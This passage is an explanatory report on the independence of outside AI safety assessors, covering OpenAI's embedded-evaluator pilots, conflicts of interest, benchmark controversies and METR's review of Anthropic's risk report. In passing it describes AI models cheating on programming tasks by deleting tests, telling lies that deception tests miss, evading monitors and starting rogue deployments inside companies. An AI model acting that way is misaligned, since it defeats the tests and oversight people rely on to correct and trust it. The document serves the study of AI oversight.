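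Apollo may interview OpenAI's employees, but it can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI for a statement. OpenAI may refuse, but Apollo can then disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

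In 2025, OpenAI's policy was to offer all its outside assessors payment, in cash or free model use, and some declined. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, while Apollo generally charges for its work.

Assessors' publication rights have improved since 2025. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing, and treated the contract's terms as confidential. Under the new agreements, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its working conditions "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the deal. A reader who knows that Apollo asked for certain logs and didn't get them can discount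 its conclusions accordingly.

OpenAI can also ask for a delay in publication. Its seven principles for outside assessors already included time to fix problems before publication, as *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September. A delay makes sense for an unfixed security hole, which attackers could use, but much less for a finding that the company tested too little.

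### Transluce's terms in detail

Transluce published unusually detailed terms before its pilot with OpenAI began. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team will work at OpenAI's offices on devices that OpenAI supplies, and OpenAI will pay for the computing power.

The team will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw reasoning. It can also see:

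- selected tests that OpenAI runs after the main stage of training to check a model's alignment;
- a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs;
- the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases, its structured arguments that a model is safe enough.

Transluce can run some of its own tests on the available models. It can ask for more access as it goes, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

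Suppose Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's deception tests misses a common kind of lie. If a released model tells such lies, Transluce can report this and describe the test's weakness. OpenAI might ask it to remove the test questions because they are confidential, and Transluce could then tell readers if the redaction had seriously affected its conclusions. If only the internal model tells such lies, Transluce can't publish the result.

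This restriction may hide the most important findings. The strongest models are often used internally first, and the public would have to wait to learn about a fault in one of them even if it affected work at OpenAI every day. The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board with authority over the company, does receive the unredacted findings, but legislators and rival developers will not see them.

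Disagreements about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the committee. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee. No regulator or outside arbitrator is involved. Charnock and colleagues would send especially serious concerns to a government body if the company's own arrangements failed to resolve them.

Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators. It plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details.

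### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce says its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". This is strong evidence that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, because Transluce signed the agreement and has no obvious reason to understate what it received.

Critics have focused on assessors' limited access to employees and internal conversations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on a pre-approved list, even if the employee contacts Apollo first.

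This makes it harder to find problems nobody expected. An assessor who already suspects a fault can request the relevant records. But an employee who knows about a different fault may not be on the list, and the assessor won't know to ask for that person.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as voluntary work with credible partners but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

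The lack of standards reasonably explains why the pilots started small. It explains less well why they fall short of the promise, since there were no standards in September either. "Employee-like" is also vague, because employees in a large company don't normally see everything. Charnock and colleagues suggest a more useful comparison with employees who do similar risk assessments, or with senior alignment researchers. The November terms require outside assessors to get permission before talking to most OpenAI staff, so they fall short by that measure unless OpenAI's own risk assessors face the same restriction.

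In early December, the dispute turned to how OpenAI was applying the published terms. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". The announcement had promised access to selected public and unreleased models, training data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He accused Apollo of trying to influence decisions while talks were continuing, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

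Nightingale sided with Apollo and argued that the access was too limited to assess the four claims. If Meinke's description is right, that is hard to dispute. Evidence from one part of one model's training could reveal a reward for subversion there, but it couldn't show that the rest of the training was sound, and it would reveal almost nothing about what models did during internal use. Chen's phrase "initial access" leaves room for OpenAI to provide more later. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that even before this dispute, Apollo had said the pilot's terms fell below its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

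The dispute also affects the debate about regulation. OpenAI has argued that the American government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that companies can keep themselves safe by hosting groups like Apollo. This can work only if those groups see enough to discover that a company isn't safe.

### Why do developers limit access?

Security is the most widely applicable reason to limit what outside assessors see, because every organization with access gives attackers another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached, but the incidents show that the concern is realistic.

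Embedded assessment can reduce this risk, because assessors work on the company's devices in its offices and the sensitive material never has to leave the building. Security is therefore a weaker reason to refuse access to a model's internals on site than to refuse it remotely.

Trade secrets are harder to protect this way, because an assessor can remember a training method without copying a file. Charnock and colleagues note that assessors on site may come across secrets by accident, and that developers may also fear assessors will discover improprieties that could lead to lawsuits or bad publicity. They suggest supervising visitors, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site, and requiring them to observe "cooling-off" periods before taking certain other jobs.

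Developers also hold their customers' private data. A log that shows how an agent misbehaved may contain a customer's source code or medical questions, and the customer never agreed to let an outside assessor read them. The developer can remove names or share logs from internal use instead, but heavy editing may remove context the assessor needs.

Assessments also take staff time. Somebody has to prepare records, answer questions and check the draft report, often during the busy weeks before a launch. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would reduce the work.

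These reasons justify some of OpenAI's terms better than others. A company Slack contains trade secrets, personal matters and customers' problems, so privacy alone would make unlimited access for outsiders hard to defend. Access to only the channels where staff discuss safety alerts would be a much smaller request. The ban on publishing any result about an internal model is harder to justify. Rivals could learn from some results how far ahead OpenAI is, but a statement that a monitor missed a certain kind of deception need not reveal how capable the model is. Where it does, the revealing details could be redacted.

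Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors should get any additional information they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI decides whether to grant each request, although Transluce can make a refusal public.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, journalists reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*).

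Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni denied the accusation in their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, which they published on 8 October. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, in which Balesni also took part. They wrote that they had followed "the working norms of the time", under which OpenAI encouraged its staff to draw on outside experts. They argued that if people could be dismissed for conduct that had been normal a month earlier, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed.

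OpenAI responded the next day in an internal memo and a public statement, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). It said that the dismissals followed an investigation, that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust", and that the decision had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) summarizes both accounts from reports by TechCrunch and CNBC.

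An outsider would need to know what the three shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed to decide between the accounts. Both could be partly true, since staff might have talked to outside researchers in ways that everybody treated as normal but the written rules did not permit. A company also must be able to act when an employee gives away secrets, even to a group with good intentions.

Korbak and colleagues say that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, interviews with those former colleagues are less useful, whatever the reason for the dismissals. METR or Apollo could be allowed to question an engineer who then volunteers nothing. The November agreements set the clearer rules for such conversations that the letter had asked for, but they also restrict who can have them.

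### Researchers without an agreement

Most academics will never work inside OpenAI or Anthropic, so they study the public product, and the terms of service may forbid even that. A researcher who sends a chatbot 500 harmful requests to see how many it refuses looks much like an attacker, and an automated system may close the account halfway through the experiment. The researcher may then avoid the subject or publish nothing, for fear of losing access to a tool the whole research group uses.

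The open letter of March 2024 grew out of a proposal by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked companies to commit to not suing people who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and to not suspending their accounts (a technical one). To keep companies from favouring friendly researchers, they suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could help decide who qualifies, and that anyone who lost an account could appeal.

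Many software companies already give security researchers similar protection by promising not to take legal action against those who report faults under agreed rules. Bommasani and colleagues recommended extending the idea to AI in their report for California's governor.

The proposal includes safeguards against criminals who pose as researchers. Researchers would have to follow disclosure rules and protect other users' privacy, and anyone who used a model to cause harm would lose the protection. A company that made the promise could still keep its filters and refuse any particular request.

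A safe harbour would leave academics at the lowest level of access. They could measure how often the public version of Heron cheats, but they couldn't read its raw reasoning or find out how the developer trained it. Transluce supports wider access for other researchers and doesn't regard embedded assessment as a replacement for public research. Developers also have much less reason to restrict public testing than embedded assessment, because most of the reasons for restricting an embedded assessor concern company secrets that a researcher testing the public product never sees.

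## Can an assessor be independent of the company it examines?

An assessor with all the access it wants still has to decide what counts as a problem. Suppose an assessor gives a fictional model, Heron, 200 programming tasks. Heron clearly cheats on six, and on another 20 it does something ambiguous, such as deleting a test that may already have been broken. Counting only the clear cases gives a cheating rate of 3%, while including the ambiguous ones gives 13%, and an honest assessor could defend either figure. Dependence on the developer matters most in cases like this, because it can bias many small decisions in the same direction without anyone falsifying a result.

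### Four kinds of dependence

Financial dependence is the most obvious kind. An assessor that gets 40% of its income from Heron's developer has a reason to prefer 3%. Paying the same fee whatever the result doesn't remove that reason, because the assessor may want the contract again next year.

An assessor that refuses payment can still lose its access. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that the amount of access an assessor gets shapes its whole method, so it may propose only the tests it expects the developer to allow. It may also accept the developer's limits on what it publishes. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help rivals, and METR was free to tell readers about the redactions. But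 any assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason not to contest a borderline redaction.

Personal ties to a developer can come from marriage, friendship, having worked together or hoping for a job. They are hard to avoid because few people understand how developers train frontier models. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, writes that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at the developers. A tie can bias a finding in either direction. Somebody who wants a job at Heron's developer may lean towards 3%, while somebody who left it after a quarrel may lean towards 13%.

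A shared outlook affects which questions an assessor asks. If the assessor and the developer's staff all believe that losing control of AI is the main danger, they may design an excellent test for it together but never check how Heron ranks job applicants. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most. A shared outlook is the hardest kind of dependence to disclose, because few people see their own assumptions as a conflict of interest.

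### Who should pay?

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The company that creates the risk bears the cost of examining it | The assessor may fear losing the next contract |
| Philanthropy | No fee depends on keeping the developer happy | Donors can stop giving, and some have investments in AI |
| Government | The assessor doesn't need repeat business | Ministers can change its priorities or cut its budget |
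| Customers | The payer wants to know the product's faults | Customers may ignore harm to other people |
| Insurers | The payer loses money if the assessment is too kind | An insurer cares mainly about losses it would have to cover |

Commercial firms can grow with demand. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*, which announced a deal with the American testing institute now called CAISI, argues that without such firms governments would have to build costly testing facilities that probably couldn't keep up. Fees also provide a steadier income than grants. And people who relied on a careless report can sue a firm that sells its professional judgement, which gives the firm a reason to be careful that a volunteer doesn't have.

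An evaluator with investors can end up partly owned by a company it evaluates, as Scale did in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of it. Scale also sold training data to the AI developers whose models it tested. The small number of developers is a further threat to independence. At a panel described in ICAEW's *Assuring AI foundation models* (2025), Franki Hackett of the accountancy firm Grant Thornton warned that a few foundation model companies could come to dominate the market, and that auditors already know how a lack of competition can threaten independence. A firm with five equal clients loses 20% of its income if it offends one and that client leaves, compared with 1% for a firm with 100.

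A nonprofit that takes no fee can publish an embarrassing result without losing a customer. It can also study questions that nobody would pay to have answered, such as whether four rival companies' internal agents could escape control. But it still needs donors, and Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the task. A nonprofit may also have less to lose in court if it makes a careless mistake.

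Public funding avoids both problems in principle. The British testing institute, UK AISI, argues that outside evaluators without conflicts of interest are more legitimate, partly because they can choose which risks to examine. However, a government may also want AI companies to invest in its country, and an institute with no power to demand access to a model still needs the developer to cooperate.

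Insurers have a more useful motive than most others who pay for assessments. An insurer that covers Heron's developer for $50 million wants to know the true cheating rate, because an assessment that understates it could lead the insurer to charge too little. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* describes this as promising, but says that insurance will probably deal mainly with legal liability and that the market first needs many of the things that assurance also lacks. Insurers also have little reason to pay for tests of the largest risks, because their losses are capped. If Heron caused $100 billion of damage, this insurer would still lose no more than $50 million.

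### What can AI assessors learn from financial audits?

Companies choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, and investors still rely on the results. The arrangement works when an auditor has more to lose by approving a false figure than by upsetting the client.

Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for ten years. The client wants to count a doubtful sale as income. If the auditor objects, there is a 30% chance that the client will hire somebody else, an expected loss of $6 million. If the auditor approves the accounts, there is a 5% chance that investors will discover the error and win $50 million from the auditor in court, an expected loss of $2.5 million. An auditor who thought only about money would approve. If a public inspector rechecked audits and raised the chance of discovery to 20%, the expected loss from approving would rise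 to $10 million, and the same auditor would object.

American rules became stricter after auditors gave in to this kind of pressure. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, limited how long one partner can lead a company's audit, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

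AI assessment has adopted some of these rules. Illinois, for instance, will ban fees that depend on the result. But the field has no equivalent of the inspection board, and an outsider who doubts a finding about an internal model usually can't repeat the test. In the example above, these gaps keep the chance of discovery near 5% or below. Running out of cash also tends to expose a company's false accounts, whereas a dangerous ability that an assessor missed may stay hidden until somebody uses it.

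Someone other than the company under examination can hire the assessor. ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits, distinguishes the party responsible for the subject from the party that commissions the examination. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the audit firm BABL AI, points out that the commissioning party may be a regulator.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers instead assigned auditors at random to a random group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later added a bonus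 for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much came from the method of payment alone. Chimney smoke is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about whether Heron meant to cheat.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

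In November 2024, the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of new, very hard mathematics problems. The best models could solve less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. It later emerged that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions, and that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about its role.

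Critics objected that OpenAI could have trained o3 on the answers and that Epoch had let people treat FrontierMath as an independent test. Some of the mathematicians might also have refused to help if they had known OpenAI was paying.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for openness. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding a separate set from the company to check the results itself. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had not used FrontierMath in developing o3 and had downloaded it only long after settling the training data.

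Epoch tested o3 when OpenAI released it in April 2025, and the model scored about 10%. This doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because Epoch used a newer set of problems and said that OpenAI might have given the model better tools or more computing power. OpenAI also said that the released model differed from the one it had tested in December.

The public evidence therefore doesn't show that funding corrupted the score, but the secrecy was itself a serious fault because readers in December couldn't allow for an interest they didn't know about. Hidden questions are better protection than a verbal promise, though a small set can detect only fairly large differences. If a model solves about 25% of 50 hidden problems, the margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points either way, so Epoch could easily miss an advantage of five points.

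### Arena and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Arena, formerly LMArena, shows visitors two anonymous answers to the same question and asks which is better. It turns millions of these votes into a ranking of models. Arena began as an academic project at Berkeley and became a company in 2025. It has raised money from investors, sells evaluation services to AI companies, and still depends on developers to supply the models it ranks.

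*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, argues that Arena favoured a few large developers. Developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score, and the researchers found that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's votes, while 83 models with openly available weights had shared about 30% between them. In one experiment, training a model on more of this data raised its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%.

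The first advantage can arise from luck alone. If 27 equally good variants are each scored with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above the variants' true level.

Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading analysis. It said that any developer could submit models for private testing, that it had told the public about the practice, and that publishing scores for models nobody could use made no sense. It added that the benchmark in the training experiment used an AI judge, so the experiment didn't show a gain on the live leaderboard.

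Part of Arena's defence is sound. If a developer releases its best variant and visitors vote on it afresh, the 20 points it gained by luck should gradually disappear. But this works only if the model on the leaderboard is the one people can use. In April 2025 Meta advertised a second-place score for Llama 4 Maverick that came from an "experimental" version, not the one it released. The public version later ranked far lower. Arena said Meta hadn't followed its policy as Arena expected, and changed the rules. Fresh votes also don't correct developers' unequal access to data, or the advantage that the right to submit models gives a company that can afford to build 27 of them.

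The critics also had an interest, since many of the paper's contributors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. The paper's count of private variants is still useful because others can examine the method and dispute it, as Arena did.

### The criticism of METR

METR refuses developers' money, but its independence has still been questioned. In September 2026, after Dario Amodei named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not one, because it had too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR itself had written that some of its staff had strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that hosted some of those companies' staff. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic under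 the standards that apply to accountants, since an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

Curi reported two more ties that month. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR.

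METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from the developers are well suited to judging what models can do.

The timing reasonably answers the charge that the investigator was examining a company their spouse helped to oversee, but it wouldn't cover any later work the investigator did on OpenAI. The argument about expertise has merit, since an investigator who has never seen a training run could miss a great deal. It explains why METR hires from the developers, but it doesn't settle whether a new recruit should assess a former employer in the first year.

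In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) described a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism. He asked how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had similar ties to oil money. He also used METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

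METR's funding rules exclude donations from employees of frontier developers, but not from everyone with an investment in one. For example, METR thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that invested in Anthropic in 2025. Such donors may have no influence on METR's work, but a reader can't easily find out what they stand to gain.

Politicians and campaigners have also accused assessors of political bias. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published by the Foundation for Freedom Online, an American group that campaigns against online censorship, compares safety evaluators to the "counter-disinformation" field and calls them a partisan class of supposedly neutral experts. Its evidence includes views on open borders that it attributes to METR's chief executive, but these have no obvious bearing on technical questions such as whether an AI agent can evade a monitor.

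Critics who think METR is too close to Anthropic should expect it to play down the company's risks, while those who think effective altruism has convinced it that disaster is near should expect it to exaggerate them. METR's record doesn't fit either expectation neatly. It has reported that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start a rogue deployment, which is unflattering to those companies. In 2025 it also published a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to do their work when they could use AI, a result that made AI look less powerful than most people in the field expected. But a few awkward findings can't rule out bias in METR's choice of questions, which is where a shared outlook would have most of its effect.

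### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published its AEF-1 standard in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. SecureBio helped to write it and explains how it applies each of the main parts:

- On access and resources, SecureBio asks for versions close to the final product and for versions without safety filters. It tells readers which ones it received and whether they were enough.
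- On conflicts of interest, it refuses funding that depends on the results and doesn't let developers control its organization or finances. It discloses other conflicts, and also says when a company has covered its costs.
- On analytic autonomy, it chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the text of its public reports.
- On transparency, it describes the tests, tools and settings in enough detail for readers to interpret the results.
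- On sensitive information, it withholds dangerous details and trade secrets, but a developer can't remove a finding for being unfavourable. SecureBio says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

These rules would have caught the secrecy around FrontierMath. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that they are weaker on personal ties. On the checklist, evaluators state whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month or is waiting for a job offer there can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

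Bak-Coleman's examples include METR's November assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist still recorded that nobody worked for both organizations. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist question required. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts. A careful evaluator would probably read it as covering a job offer, but a less careful one could complete the checklist without mentioning the offer.

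AEF-1 prohibits the developer under examination from controlling the evaluator, but this clause doesn't mention the developer's competitors. If Anthropic still has its stake in Goodfire, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it when assessing OpenAI, but the stake alone wouldn't disqualify Goodfire. Nothing in the announcements suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

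AEF-1 deals best with direct payments and ownership. It makes poor access visible, but it can't make a developer invite an evaluator back. Bak-Coleman adds that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. AEF-1 also doesn't address evaluators who share the developer's outlook, since an evaluator could meet every condition and still test only the risks that the developer already worries about.

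### The letter of 18 September 2026

The Forum went further in an open letter about embedded evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), whose first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and have full editorial control. Frontier developers shouldn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings.
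2. Developers should host several evaluators with different expertise and viewpoints, and let them explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and working conditions. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and redactions should be limited in both time and purpose.
4. Companies shouldn't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether with lawsuits or by other means. Evaluators also need funding that will survive such a conclusion.
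5. Evaluators should get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff.

The first condition rules out *other* business with the developer, so an evaluator may still charge for the evaluation. A company like Apollo can meet it, but a firm that also sells training data to the same developer can't. The fourth condition addresses the fear of losing income more directly, although the letter doesn't specify who would provide the protected funding.

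Only the second condition addresses the problem of evaluators sharing an outlook, and it would work best if their outlooks differed. Four teams that trained together and worry about the same risks might agree for the wrong reasons, and under the letter the developer could still choose all four. If all four study scheming, for example, adding a team that studies discrimination would probably reveal more than adding a fifth that studies scheming.

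The only rule on personal ties is a general requirement to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. The company also still decides whether to grant access. The ban on retaliation helps during an assessment, but a company that declines to renew an agreement can give a reason other than retaliation.

### Qualified assessors and neutral money

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together, has proposed treating assessment more like an established profession. Its *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends an agreed list of skills, professional standards, regular checks of assessors' competence, and public registers of professional bodies' members. These bodies would investigate complaints, publish the outcomes and remove members for serious misconduct. Assessors would also have to insure themselves against claims over bad work once suitable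 insurance exists.

This would expose assessors to some of the risks that the financial auditor in the earlier example faces. An assessor that reported Heron's cheating rate as 3% without a good reason could lose its registration as well as its reputation. However, the proposals don't change how assessors are paid, and the competent people on a register may well all know one another. If a profession teaches every new member the same tests, its members can also all miss the same problems.

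According to the companion report on demand and incentives, regulation, legal liability and customers' expectations are likely to create demand for assessments, but policymakers may need to act more directly to secure access to models. A buyer who refuses to use Heron without an outside assessment gives the developer a commercial reason to give an assessor access, but also a reason to choose one who will approve Heron quickly.

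The people who shaped these proposals have interests of their own. The working group named in Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* includes staff from Microsoft, Adobe and several firms that sell assurance, alongside civil society groups and public officials. Resaro, one of the assurance firms, led the fourth report, Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, and used it to present its own method. The report still makes a fair point that large companies can pay for thorough assessments designed around their own use of AI, while small companies usually can't, though they may be least able to cope when a system fails.

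Other proposals aim to reduce the developer's power to choose its assessor. Tech Policy Press suggests that frontier developers pay into a common fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum. An assessor would no longer need a fee from the company it was examining. But the same companies set up the Forum, so they could still influence the industry's assessors as a group unless someone else decided how to spend the money.

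The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a separate body handle accreditation and funding, because developers now either produce the evidence for their own safety claims or choose the outside firms that do. If that body also assigned assessors to developers, the arrangement would be close to the one that worked in Gujarat. It would still need experts without close ties to the companies, and a law or binding agreement to give them access. The EU may be the first to test parts of this approach, since its AI Office can appoint experts to examine a model and has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the workshop.

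## What happens when an assessor and a developer disagree?

A developer may reject an assessor's findings even when the assessor has good access and no conflicts of interest. METR and Anthropic disagreed twice in 2026 about Anthropic's claims, and published enough for outsiders to see both positions. Both disagreements were about the risk that AI models might take over AI research, or speed it up so much that new models arrived faster than people could make them safe.

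### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its argument started with AI research, the field it knows best. Opus 4.6 couldn't do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and Anthropic treated a model's ability at AI research as an early sign of what it could do in other fields. If the model couldn't automate AI research, it presumably couldn't automate research on biological weapons either.

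Models had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Eleven people chose the lowest option, "Unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more doubtful on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

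METR saw the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations, some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for faster progress, and examples of mistakes Opus 4.6 had made. It learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one didn't answer.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* contains nine objections, including two that METR expected Anthropic to resolve. METR called an objection significant if it added real uncertainty without overturning the main conclusion, and minor if it was very unlikely to change that conclusion.

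| METR's objection | Severity | Cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Significant | Data |
| The lowest possible answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant | Method |
| Employees may misjudge what AI can do | Significant | Method |
| Anthropic gave no argument for treating AI research as an early sign of other dangerous research | Significant | Method |
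| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor | Method |
| The survey's wording may have encouraged low answers | Minor | Method |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor | Method |
| Anthropic ruled out only full automation | Significant | Threshold |
| The published claim left out the word "modest" | Minor | Definition |

The 50% cutoff meant that an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 0.1%. If all 16 had thought 45%, the survey would have looked very reassuring, although nobody would call a 45% chance very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

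METR also had its own evidence that people are bad at answering this sort of question. In its 2025 trial, programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Anthropic's employees may have erred in either direction, especially in judging how well a model they had hardly used could perform with better tools.

A better survey wouldn't resolve the objection about full automation, however. Suppose AI wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only chose what to study. This would fall short of full automation, but METR argued that it could still speed up AI progress enormously and create the same dangers. Anthropic had shown, at best, that its model was below a threshold that METR considered too high.

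METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because it had measured the model's abilities itself and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed and asked for much more information. The agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a company has no evidence from public use when it decides whether to release a model, and it never gets any for a model it keeps internal.

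METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. It then wrote two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would correct the miscount and add the word "modest". Anthropic could have vetoed publication at this stage but allowed both versions to appear in May without redactions. METR (2026) recommends the original version to readers. The expected corrections addressed only two of the nine objections.

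Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes since the previous report, including a new threshold for the automation of AI research and new rules for reviewing risk reports. METR had criticized Anthropic's focus on full automation, so METR's review may have contributed to the new threshold. But Anthropic could also have had its own reasons, and the order of events doesn't show whether the review played a part.

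### Is 1.97 less than two?

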